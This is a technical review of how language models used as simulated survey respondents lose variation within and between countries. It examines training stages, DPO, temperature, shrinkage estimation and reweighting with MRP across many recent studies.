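The hypothesis is less convincing as an account of a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict the next word of a text. The penalty there is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If 60% of people say yes and the model gives yes a probability q, the expected penalty is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

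which is lowest at q = 0.6. This rewards the right distribution, and a model that was certain of yes would face an infinite penalty. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame this kind of training for the flattening, but the formula suggests looking at later training, or at how researchers turn the model's probabilities into answers.

### Statistical models lose variation too

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with ordinary statistical models on a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. Each model predicted a respondent's answers to 14 questions from five demographic facts about that person. All but the logistic regression also received the person's answers to 28 other questions. Only the statistical models had been trained on data from other respondents, about 960 of them.

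| Method | Correct answers | Spread of predictions relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The regression had the least information and its predictions varied least, as expected from the law of total variance. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, also lost more than a quarter of the spread. Some loss is therefore normal for any method that predicts individuals from incomplete information. Qwen and gpt-oss kept more of the spread than the forest but made larger errors, so part of their extra variation was error. Their prompts also included the national distribution of answers to each question, which may have kept their predictions varied. These ratios cover all respondents together, so they don't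 show whether groups within Taiwan moved closer together.

To test whether safety training causes the loss, Ku and colleagues also used versions of the models whose tendency to refuse requests had been removed. The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma. So training to refuse is unlikely to be the general cause, though this procedure leaves the rest of a model's later training in place.

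### Variation at each stage of training

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei followed one model through its later training. The model began as Llama 3.1 70B, a base model that had learned only to predict text. The Tulu 3 project then trained it on example requests with good replies (instruction tuning), on pairs of better and worse replies (preference training), and with rewards for answers that a program can check. Ziaei added a final stage of training on answers to the World Values Survey.

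The test used 10,000 human answers from 12 countries to six questions that were not in the survey training. Each model received a profile of about 60 words covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and position on two broad value scales. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers, then averaged the ratios.

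| Stage | Correct answers | Within-country spread relative to people | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Checkable rewards | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model plus survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

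Instruction tuning halved the spread and hardly improved accuracy. It also created a gap between Western and other countries that the base model didn't have. A similar gap appeared in the other instruction-tuned models, except for the Qwen 3.5 9B family, where it was at most 0.08.

The base model's spread was partly error. Ziaei took each model's single most likely answer, so all the variation came from differences between profiles. The base model's answers missed the respondents' by 1.12 scale points on average, compared with 0.93 after instruction tuning, but its overall answer distributions were the closest to the human ones. It also received a plainer prompt than the other models because it cannot hold a conversation, which may explain some of the drop in spread from 1.22 to 0.59.

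### Training on individual survey answers

Ziaei's survey training raised the model's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% on questions it had not trained on, though training and testing used the same 12 countries. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, and always giving the most common answer in each country would have scored 63.2%, though neither method produces any variation within countries. Much of the gain could therefore come from the model moving closer to the majority answer.

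The training method may explain why this happened. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to prefer one of them. Here, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the other was a different answer that someone else had given to the same question. For a yes/no question on which 60% of people with the same profile say yes, yes is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs. A model that fits these pairs perfectly satisfies

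β × (change in the log-odds of yes) = log(0.6/0.4),

where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Ziaei used β = 0.05. The log-odds would then rise by 0.405/0.05, or about 8.1, which multiplies the odds of yes by more than 3,000. In practice, a single pass through the training data may stop well short of this. But DPO with such a low β pushes even a modest majority toward unanimity, so training on real people's answers is no guarantee of realistic variation.

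The loss was most severe in Nigeria, where the survey-trained model kept 11% of the human spread, compared with 87% in Britain. Ziaei estimated how much of this spread the profiles could explain by comparing the answers of people with nearly identical profiles. A program that gave the true average answer for each profile would keep 31% of the spread in Nigeria and 35% in Britain. The model therefore greatly understated the differences between Nigerian profiles, while its British figure was higher because its answers followed the profiles more strongly than real people's do.

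Reinforcement learning on the survey answers did not help either. When Ziaei rewarded the smaller Qwen model for matching each person's answer, the model barely changed. Another version rewarded each answer in proportion to how common it was among people in the same country. A model maximises this reward by always giving the most common answer, as in Li, Li and Qiu's proof, rather than by matching the distribution. Accuracy rose from 38% to 47.5%, but the spread of answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21 of the human level.

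Ziaei did not systematically compare the differences between country means, but on one question they disappeared. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, the survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, so the spread ratio between countries was also zero. The human means were 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria.

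### Group differences before and after later training

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured differences between groups. The study used three pairs of open models, each a base model and a version of it trained further, and 59 questions about economics from a Pew survey of Americans. The models answered in their own words as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. Another language model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options.

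For each pair of groups, the researchers calculated what share of answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. The differences between groups were 66% to 70% as large in the base models' answers as in the human answers, and 2.0 to 2.2 times as large in the later versions' answers. The base models were also better at identifying which groups differ most, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the later versions.

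Later training therefore seems to have turned compression into exaggeration, but this measure can't show whether the group means moved apart. The later versions' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording. If their answers also fall into fewer options, that can inflate this measure as well as CDP. The base models' compression is also somewhat uncertain, because the sorting model agreed only moderately with a human expert (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement) and random sorting errors make groups look more alike.

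Later training helped more when the researchers asked directly for the distribution of answers. For the larger Olmo model, the share of answers in the wrong option fell from 22% before this training to 19% after it. When the same two versions of the model simulated people, the share rose from 27% to 43%. A model can thus describe fairly accurately how opinion is divided and still fail to reproduce that division when it answers as individuals.

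### Can randomness restore the variation?

The simplest remedy people have tried is to raise the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature T, an answer with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). At 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, at 1 it samples answers according to their original probabilities, and above 1 it gives unlikely answers more often.

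When Ziaei raised the temperature of the survey-trained Tulu model from 0 to 1, only 3.7% of its answers changed, and their spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51 of the human level. For the survey-trained Qwen model, the spread rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Both models must have been nearly certain of most answers, since sampling changed so little. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4. At 1.4 the text became incoherent. It contained as many unusual words and phrases as the human answers, but the opinions in it still varied less than the human ones.

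Mixing answers from two models worked somewhat better. Ziaei replaced a random 5% of the Tulu model's answers with answers the Qwen model gave before its survey training. On data not used to choose that percentage, the spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62 of the human level and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. In Nigeria the spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

Some of this recovery may have little to do with real minority opinions. If a share α of answers comes from the first model and the rest from the second, the variance of the mixture is

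αV₁ + (1 − α)V₂ + α(1 − α)(m₁ − m₂)²,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the models' answers and m₁ and m₂ their means. The last term depends only on how much the models disagree. If one always answered 1 on a ten-point scale and the other always answered 8, a 95:5 mixture would have a standard deviation of 1.5, although neither model's answers vary at all. The mixed distributions did come slightly closer to the human ones (the average distance that answers would have to move fell from 0.54 to 0.51 scale points), so the added variation wasn't entirely noise.

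Ziaei also changed the prompt for GPT-4o, whose answers began at 0.61 of the human spread. Asking it to answer as one randomly drawn person with the profile, and not to give the most typical or acceptable answer, raised the ratio to 0.68. Asking for a distribution and then drawing an answer from it raised the ratio to 1.34, above the human level. With this method, the simulated answers on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, varied twice as much as the real ones. Accuracy fell from 51% to 39.5%, but some loss is unavoidable when a model stops giving everyone the most likely answer.

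### Training on whole distributions by country

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on each country's distribution of answers, without simulating individuals. They gave a model a country, a question and its answer options, and took the probabilities of the option letters as its prediction. The training then reduced

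Σ P(option) log[P(option)/Q(option)],

where P is the share of people in the country who chose the option and Q is the model's probability for it. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions match, so a model gains nothing by giving all the probability to the most common answer.

The researchers trained seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. They tested the models on new questions, on African and middle-income countries left out of the training, and on new questions in those countries. They scored similarity to the human distribution of answers from 0 to 1. Training raised the average score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.61 to 0.82. The trained model scored 0.88 to 0.89 for new countries on questions from the training, but only 0.78 on new questions, whether or not the countries were new. On a different survey, run by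 Pew, its score rose from about 0.61 to 0.76.

When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.79, keeping more than four fifths of its gain over the untrained model. The correct country name added only about 0.04, so the training mainly taught the model how people in general answer such questions.

Cao and colleagues compared the distributions that two versions of Llama 3 predicted for different countries, using new questions in new countries. The base version initially gave almost the same distribution for every country, and training increased the differences slightly. The instruction-tuned version began with larger differences, which training reduced. After training, both versions' predictions varied less between countries than the survey answers did. The researchers did not report the spread of country means or the variation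 within countries. Some of the instruction-tuned version's initial differences may have come from placing too much probability on single options.

A model that makes the best use of limited knowledge would also predict answers that are too similar across countries under this kind of training. If it cannot tell whether 30% or 70% of a country's people say yes, and both are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected divergence is 50%. That prediction preserves plenty of disagreement within the country but moves the country's estimate toward the middle. Rewarding accurate guesses about individuals removes variation within groups, whereas rewarding accurate distributions can preserve it and still compress the differences between groups.

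### Personas built from people's values

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tried to improve the country means with better profiles. They took real respondents' answers to the World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by how traditional or secular they are and by whether people put survival or self-expression first. They turned each answer into a short description, gave a model one person's descriptions at a time, and averaged the model's answer probabilities over many people from the country.

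They tested 12 models on other survey questions in the United Kingdom and nine countries at the edges of the map. In most combinations of model and country, the value personas gave more accurate country means than demographic profiles or the country's name alone. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana that the models had represented poorly. Adding the person's nationality to the values helped only a little.

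Abels and colleagues reported the error of each country's mean but not the spread ratio or the pattern correlation. They found that answers based on the country's name fell short of the country's real position on the map. More accurate means for countries at the edges of the map may therefore also be further apart, but the published errors don't establish this. The method requires survey answers about values from every country it simulates, so none of the ten countries was new in the way Cao and colleagues' test countries were. A researcher with such data could also fit a regression to human answers from other countries, but the main comparisons did not include one.

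The value personas still produced too little variation within countries, so the researchers adjusted the probabilities after the model had answered. Raising the temperature alone would pull the average answer toward the middle of the scale. To prevent this, they added a second factor:

new probability of option k ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ),

where rₖ is the option's value on the scale. Here β is unrelated to the setting in DPO and takes whatever value keeps the mean unchanged. The following invented example uses a four-point scale and T = 2.

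| Probabilities | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the model | 1.0% | 4.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% | 2.99 | 0.36 |
| Temperature only | 6.8% | 13.6% | 64.4% | 15.2% | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Temperature with the mean fixed | 4.5% | 11.1% | 65.3% | 19.1% | 2.99 | 0.69 |

Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using only the other questions, and the adjusted answers varied about as much as the human ones. The method also avoids the incoherent text that high temperatures caused in GPT-4, because it adjusts the probabilities of the answer options.

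The adjustment does not change k between countries, because every country keeps its mean. Raising the temperature alone would usually worsen the compression by moving the means of high and low countries toward the middle of the scale. A researcher can therefore give each country a realistic range of opinion and still leave the countries too similar.

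## Is the compression in model answers the same as statistical shrinkage?

A forecaster who knows little about 30 countries should give similar guesses for all of them. Compression in language model answers could be sensible for the same reason, as shrinkage is in small-area estimation. The evidence supports this only in part. In controlled experiments, language models give answers closer to typical values when information is poor, and some of their estimates for countries are about as spread out as their accuracy warrants. But there is little sign that this effect is stronger for countries the models have less information about, and the answers often centre on the wrong level. Nobody can calculate the right amount of shrinkage without human data.

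### Spread and accuracy

In a well-made pooled estimate, k equals r, so the slope r/k is 1. A slope below 1 means the estimates differ too much for their accuracy, even if they differ less than the true means do. A slope above 1 means they are too close together.

Neither Eriksson and colleagues nor Wang published this slope for individual questions, but dividing the average r by the average k gives a rough substitute. These are the results for the norms study:

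| Model | r/k | r/k without reply noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The models placed societies less than half as far apart as the survey did, but this was still too far given how poorly they identified the pattern of differences. Noise in the models' replies can explain the excess because it adds spread and lowers r, whereas survey noise can't because it lowers r and k by the same factor. Without the reply noise, the ratio of r to k is close to 1 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so their long-run average answers may be compressed by about the right amount. Claude gave nearly the same reply each time, so nearly all of its excess spread is systematic.

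Averages over scenarios can mislead, however. Eriksson and colleagues also fitted a line in the other direction, predicting the model's estimates from the survey means, for 16 societies and all scenarios together. For a single scenario, this slope is k × r. Multiplying GPT-5's average k and r in that comparison gives 0.46 × 0.24, or 0.11, but the fitted slope was 0.40. The combined slope gives the most weight to scenarios on which societies differ most, and the models also tend to be more accurate on those. If r on these scenarios were 0.62, GPT-5's average for kissing, k would have to be about 0.65 to produce a slope of 0.40, and r/k would be close to 1. GPT-5's estimates were therefore probably more spread out where its information was better, as careful estimation requires. The excess spread may lie mostly in scenarios such as reading a newspaper, where GPT-5 should have given almost the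 same figure for every society.

The small model Qwen had the opposite problem. Wang's medians give a slope of 0.52/0.22, or 2.4, with only the country and basic demographics in the prompt, and 0.44/0.28, or 1.6, with the full profile. On a typical question, moving the countries further apart would have reduced the error. But Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The slope is negative on those, so moving the countries apart would increase the error.

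*Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) applied the same test to population figures for small areas in the United States. A tenfold difference in real population became about a fourfold difference in GPT-6.1-Sol's answers and a 2.2-fold difference in Grok 4.7's. The study calls this shrinkage, "the sound response of an estimator that is uncertain about an area". The slope of real population on the model's answer, both in logarithms, was 0.63 for GPT-6.1-Sol and 0.80 for Grok, and it was below 1 in eight of nine settings, so the pull toward the average was, if anything, too weak. If both of GPT-6.1-Sol's figures come from straight-line fits to the same answers, the correlation between its answers and the real populations (r) was about 0.6, and the ratio of their spreads (k) was almost 1. Errors would then have replaced the real variation that the pull removed.

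Models can also exaggerate differences when they have plenty of information. The models in the norms study rated the scenarios within a society too far apart, with an r/k of only 0.54 to 0.62. Best guesses should vary less than the true values, so these models don't shrink everything they estimate.

### Countries with little information

In Morris's formula, the estimates for groups with few respondents move furthest toward the centre. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to few respondents is probably little training text about a country.

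The models' larger errors in less developed societies are weak evidence for this, because poor information makes any estimate less accurate, whether or not the estimator pulls it toward the centre. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how typical a society's norms were and how much its ratings varied, a one-standard-deviation increase in development changed the error by only −0.17 to 0.15 standard deviations, depending on the model. This adjustment may remove too much of the effect of development, because development and the variation in ratings are strongly correlated (0.71).

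A more direct test is to regress the departures of a model's answers from the international average on the society's actual departures. The slope measures how much of the actual departures the model reproduces. For well-made pooled estimates, it equals w, the weight given to the society's own data.

| Model | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
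| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The table does not support the idea that models pull harder on countries with scarcer text. If they did, the West should have the highest slopes, but Asia has the highest for every model, and Africa's are at least as high as the West's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the West, because survey noise lowers the slope most in societies whose norms are close to the international average, and developed societies tend to be among them. The intervals are also wide, from 0.26 to 0.51 for GPT-5 in Asia. Ziaei's survey-trained model lost far more variation in Nigeria than in Britain, but that was variation within countries.

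The best evidence for the analogy comes from simpler tasks. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate positions on a line, ratios of line lengths, distances in a maze and the durations of conversations. The prompts included earlier trials, which showed what values were typical. The researchers described each estimate as a weighted average of the current stimulus and a typical value, the same form as a pooled estimate. They then made the stimulus less informative by blurring images, or made the typical values clearer, for example by including more earlier trials. The more accurate models generally responded correctly, by giving more weight to the typical value.

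They did not always do so optimally. GPT-5 Mini judged maze distances from text almost perfectly, but when it also received an image, it gave too much weight to the image, which was less reliable. The prompt in these experiments also supplied both the typical values and the noise. When estimating a country's norms, a model has to rely on its training for the typical values and for any indication of how good its information is.

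Ma and colleagues also point out that estimates close to the middle are weak evidence of shrinkage by themselves, because a fixed bias toward any value would look the same. Stronger evidence would be a weight that changes with the quality of the information, but studies of country differences have mostly measured only the compression.

Models can detect a complete lack of information. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked two models to guess the effect of each variable in regressions, including one on New York housing data. With the variables' names hidden, Claude Opus 4.7 gave zero for every effect, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave zero or nearly zero. This is equivalent to shrinking an estimate all the way to a neutral value. A country's name always provides some information, so estimating how little it gives about a particular norm is harder.

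### The centre of the pull

Pooled estimates have roughly the right overall average because they are centred on the grand mean or on a regression prediction fitted to the groups, but the models' answers are often too high or too low overall. In the norms study, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.32 for GPT-5, 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.64 for GPT-5.4. The standard deviation of their estimates across societies was typically 0.25 to 0.29 points, so for three of the models the error in the overall average was larger than the spread between societies.

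Qwen's answers were too high in all 30 countries. To measure the damage, Wang used Lin's concordance coefficient, which multiplies r by a factor that is 1 only if both the level and the spread are right:

factor = 2/(k + 1/k + u²),

where u is the error in the overall average divided by the geometric mean of the two spreads. The median factor was 0.13, so 87% of the agreement that the ranking allowed was lost. With a k of 0.28 and the right level, the factor would have been 0.52. The wrong level therefore did a great deal of damage beyond that of the compression. Subtracting a constant from each question's answers would have reduced the typical error by 54% to 64%, depending on how one averages.

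Shrinkage can pull estimates toward a wrong centre. Stein's original estimator pulled toward a guessed value, which could be far from the average of the groups. If the guess is too high by an amount d, the pooled estimates are too high by (1 − w)d on average. A statistician's data limit this error, because direct estimates that lie far from the guess raise the estimate of A and so reduce the pull. A language model answering without survey data has no such safeguard.

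The models' default answers, given when the prompt named no society, are a poor candidate for a grand mean. They were 0.19 to 0.23 points from the average of the answers for all named societies, little or no closer than a typical society was.

### The effect of added information

Good predictors raise both the spread of pooled estimates relative to the true spread (k) and their correlation with the true values (r). Qwen's fuller profiles raised k but lowered r. Leaving aside the error in level, the squared error is A(1 + k² − 2kr), where A is the true variance between countries. This was 82% of A with the short profile and 83% with the full one, so the added spread did not make the answers more accurate.

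Household income accounted for much of the harm. Removing it from the full profile had nearly the same effect as removing education, work and income together. The correlations were worse with these details even for questions about income, where they should have helped most. Wang argues that relying on the country's name is not simply a good use of the best available clue, because a model that weighted clues by their value would not become less accurate when it received more valid ones.

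Prompts in local languages had mixed effects in the norms study. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both k and r rose, and r/k increased slightly, from 0.51 to 0.57 for GPT-5 and from 0.65 to 0.74 for Gemini. We would expect this if the local language gave the models access to useful information. For Claude Opus 4.6, k rose much more than r, so r/k fell from 0.59 to 0.35.

### No known error variance

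A statistician can estimate the sampling variance D from the number of respondents and the variation in their answers, and then use it to calculate the own-data weight, A/(A + D). A language model's estimate has no sample size, and the variation between its replies, though easy to measure, is a poor substitute for D. In the norms study, 94% of the variance in Claude Opus 4.6's estimates across societies was repeatable. Treating the rest as D would give a weight of 0.94 and leave the estimates almost unchanged, but the r/k of 0.49 suggests that the model's differences between societies should be cut by about half.

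More replies don't solve this, because they share the same errors. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors of different draws, different wordings of the prompt and models from different companies. If n estimates each have error variance D and their errors correlate at ρ, their average has an error variance of

D[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With ρ = 0.92, averaging 20 estimates lowers the variance by less than 8%, compared with 95% if the errors were independent. Asking the model how certain it is doesn't help much either. The ranges implied by the models' stated uncertainty contained between 10% and 100% of the true values, depending on the dataset and model.

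Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimated something like a sample size for language models. They took questions that people had already answered and built confidence intervals from different numbers of simulated answers. They then found the largest number for which the intervals still contained the human average often enough. After an adjustment for how much they had widened the intervals, that number indicates how many people the model is worth. GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on US opinion questions. On school mathematics questions, all eight models were worth about 20 students or fewer.

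For a yes/no question, 58 respondents would give a standard error of about 6.6 points. This is not a usable value for D because it describes the model's error across questions about one population. It doesn't measure how large the error is for Nigeria compared with Germany, or how much of the error is common to all countries and so cancels out in comparisons between them. Obtaining it also requires human answers.

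The right weight for a model-based correction can be very low. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) used human data to estimate how much of such a correction to apply to experimental results, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The typical weight was 0.11 to 0.12.

### Best guesses and simulated populations

The analogy works best when a researcher asks a model for a country's average. If the model has poor information, a low k is not a fault as long as r is equally low. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may come close to this standard once enough replies are averaged. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether their models lacked information about societies or whether the prompts failed to bring it out. An r/k near 1 is compatible with either explanation, since it shows only that the spread of the answers suits their accuracy.

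A simulated sample, by contrast, is supposed to reproduce a population, including the differences between countries, and best guesses cannot do that. If support for a policy is normally distributed across countries, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 8 points, about 11% of countries have majority support. The best pooled estimates in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so only about 4% of countries would appear to have majority support.

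An uncertain simulator could preserve the spread by drawing each country's mean at random from its range of plausible values. On average this gives a k of 1, but it lowers the correlation from r to r² and doubles the expected squared error. In the example, the correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.50 and the typical error would rise from 5.7 to 8 points. Unless the information is perfect, no single set of figures can give both the most accurate estimate for each country and the right differences between countries.

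Simulated respondents must also disagree with one another as much as real people do. Wang found that Qwen's answers varied within countries only about 0.6 times as much as the survey answers did. Qwen's country means were too close together both for a realistic population and, with an r/k of 2.4 or 1.6, for a set of best guesses. Caution about uncertain countries may therefore account for some of Qwen's compression, but it cannot justify all of it.

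## Can reweighting simulated respondents recover the lost differences?

Reweighting can correct a simulated sample that contains the wrong mix of people, but it can't change the answers the model gives for each kind of person. In the studies of differences between countries, those answers are the larger problem, so reweighting recovers little of the lost differences.

### Two errors in a simulated average

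Hou and Wang split the error of a simulated average into two parts. Let p be a group's share of the population and q its share of the simulated sample. Let μ be the group's real average answer and ν its simulated one. Summing over groups, the error is

Σ (q − p)ν + Σ p(ν − μ).

The first sum is the composition error, which comes from simulating too many people in some groups and too few in others. The second is the response error, which comes from wrong answers within the groups. In their example, two groups of equal size answer a yes/no question:

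| | Share in group 1 | Share in group 2 | Yes in group 1 | Yes in group 2 | Yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Simulation, unweighted | 70% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| Simulation, correct weights | 50% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The composition error is −8 points and the response error is +10, so the unweighted simulation is only 2 points off. Correct weights remove the composition error but not the response error, which leaves the estimate 10 points off. The unweighted estimate was close only because the sample had too many respondents from the group that tends to say no, which offset most of the model's bias toward yes.

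Researchers could also calculate the composition error from the real answers and weight the response error by the simulated shares. The results are the same here because the model is 10 points too high in both groups. When the errors differ between groups, the size of each part depends on the choice of method, so Hou and Wang advise researchers to state it.

The weights changed the overall average but neither group's figure. Everyone with the same profile gets the same weight, so if 80 of 200 simulated people in a group say yes, a weight of 1.5 turns them into 120 of 300, which is still 40%. The same is true of real respondents. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) uses a Korean media survey to estimate usage rates for 14 combinations of sex and age. Weighting the respondents to match the population's sex and age totals leaves the direct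 estimates for those combinations unchanged. Kim therefore also weighted by education, but with 100 respondents the average error was 10.9 points with or without the weights.

Reweighting also can't recover the difference in Hou and Wang's example, where the model simulates groups at 30% and 70% as 50% each, because any weighted average of 50% and 50% is 50%.

### Weighting simulated countries

Suppose a researcher poststratifies simulated countries, and the model answers alike for the same demographic cell everywhere, so that a 40-year-old male graduate gives the same answers in Portugal as in Finland. The estimated difference between countries c and d is then

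Σ (p_c − p_d)ν,

where p_c and p_d are a cell's shares of the two populations and the sum runs over the cells. The countries differ only through their demographic mix.

Reweighting usually produces only small differences between populations. If 60% of simulated graduates and 40% of other simulated respondents say yes, the estimate is 50% for a country where half the people are graduates and 46% for one where 30% are. The estimates are 4 points apart even if the real difference is 30 points. In general, the difference can't exceed the gap between the cells with the highest and lowest answers, multiplied by the share of people who would have to change cells to make the two populations match. Weighting by sex therefore creates almost no difference between most countries, even if the model's answers for men and women are far apart, because most countries have nearly the same proportion of each.

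The mix of simulated respondents may not even rank countries correctly. When Wang's prompts gave only sex, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country means was −0.03.

Naming the country in the prompt lets the model's answers for the same cell differ between countries, but reweighting doesn't remove any compression in those answers. Wang's profiles came from real respondents in each country, so the composition error was close to zero before any weighting. The low spread ratios of 0.22 and 0.28 therefore came almost entirely from the model's answers.

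Models also seem to reproduce demographic differences better than cultural ones. In a comparison across 74 countries that Hou and Wang review, simulated answers agreed with human ones on 77.8% of demographic associations but only 48.1% of cultural dimensions. Poststratification uses the demographic associations, which models reproduce better, but much of the difference between countries is between people who are demographically alike.

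Chen and colleagues tested reweighting on their own simulated respondents. They had chosen the profiles to cover combinations of education and race in the US survey and all the countries in the international one, so the groups' shares did not match those in the population. Weighting each group to its real share left the distance between simulated and human answers essentially unchanged.

Correct weights can also shift an estimate toward the model's least accurate answers. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income or employment were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. If a set of profiles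 contains too few such people, a researcher should still give them more weight, but this may increase the response error while reducing the composition error.

### When reweighting helps

Weights work well when the sample is skewed but the answers within each profile are roughly right, as can happen when real people volunteer for surveys. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023) recounts that MRP gave good sub-national estimates from an extremely large but unrepresentative sample of volunteers. A later version of the paper, by Cerina and Duch (2025), applied MRP to social media accounts from the run-up to the 2020 US presidential election. A language model read the posts and recorded each user's demographic characteristics and voting behaviour, and MRP then estimated the vote in each state. The model was classifying evidence that real people had left, so it did not have to invent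 their opinions. The main remaining problem was that social media users are not typical voters, which weights can help correct.

Some simulations get the mix of people in a population wrong, and weighting could reduce that error. For example, Chae and colleagues' detailed profiles described much the same mix of people in every country. Weighting each country's profiles to match its real population would restore the part of the differences between countries that comes from who lives in them.

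Weighting must match the sample to the population on the right combinations of characteristics. In an invented example, young men, young women, older men and older women each make up a quarter of the population, but the simulated sample is 40% young men, 40% older women and 10% each of the others. The totals for age and sex are already correct, so weighting to those totals changes nothing. If 90% of the simulated young men and 50% of everyone else say yes, the estimate is 66%. Weighting to the four combinations corrects it to 60%.

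Reweighting can't add people who are missing from the profiles. Kim's set of Korean personas contained nobody under 19, so the simulated 10-to-19 group consisted entirely of 19-year-olds. Its figures matched those of real 19-year-olds far better than those of the real 10-to-19 group. A researcher can check for such gaps before generating any answers.

Variables closely related to the question can produce much larger differences between places than age or sex can. Suppose 60% of voters in one state and 40% in another voted Democratic at the last election. In both states, 80% of Democratic voters and 20% of the others support a policy, so overall support is 56% and 44%. Weighting simulated people by past vote could reproduce this 12-point gap if the model answered correctly for both groups. But if the model exaggerates the difference, with 95% of Democratic voters and 5% of the others in support,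 the weighted estimates are 59% and 41%, an 18-point gap.

If states differed only in their party mix, the ratio of simulated to real spread between states would equal the model's party gap divided by the real one. Bang and colleagues found party-gap ratios of 1.4 to 2.2, so weighting by party could turn compression between states into exaggeration. Members of the same party also differ from state to state, and weighting by party misses those differences. The two errors could offset each other, making the overall spread look realistic even though both errors remain.

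Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large US election study and found that the models relied heavily on each person's stated party on every issue. They did much worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. Changing only the order of a person's characteristics in the prompt could move the estimate of overall opinion by 10 points or more. The people and their correct weights were the same in both versions, so the shift came entirely from the answers.

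Values such as those in Abels and colleagues' personas could also serve as weighting variables where a survey has measured them, since they differ between countries and are closely related to many opinions. One version of Bang and colleagues' method adjusts the simulated answers separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans to match tabulations from a human sample. This version uses people's answers to the question itself, so it is no longer reweighting by profile.

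### Simulated and human respondents in the same MRP model

Gordon, Petrova and colleagues (2026) tested poststratification directly in *Do Richer Personas Improve LLM Survey Simulation?* They surveyed a politically representative online sample of 996 Americans about politics and consumer matters, and an AI interviewer questioned participants at length. They then simulated the survey with no personal information, with demographic profiles, and with profiles plus the interview transcripts.

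According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating individuals from demographic profiles produced about three times as much error as asking the model once for the overall distribution of answers. The simulated people gave stereotyped, typical answers too often. Using transcripts halved the loss of variation, but the results were still worse than those from the single request. The error fell by 35% to 48% when the model gave a probability for each of a simulated person's possible answers instead of choosing one.

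The researchers applied the same MRP model to the simulated respondents as to the human ones. Kim and Gordon both report that this did not reduce the remaining error in the distributions. No method was as accurate as a second human sample.

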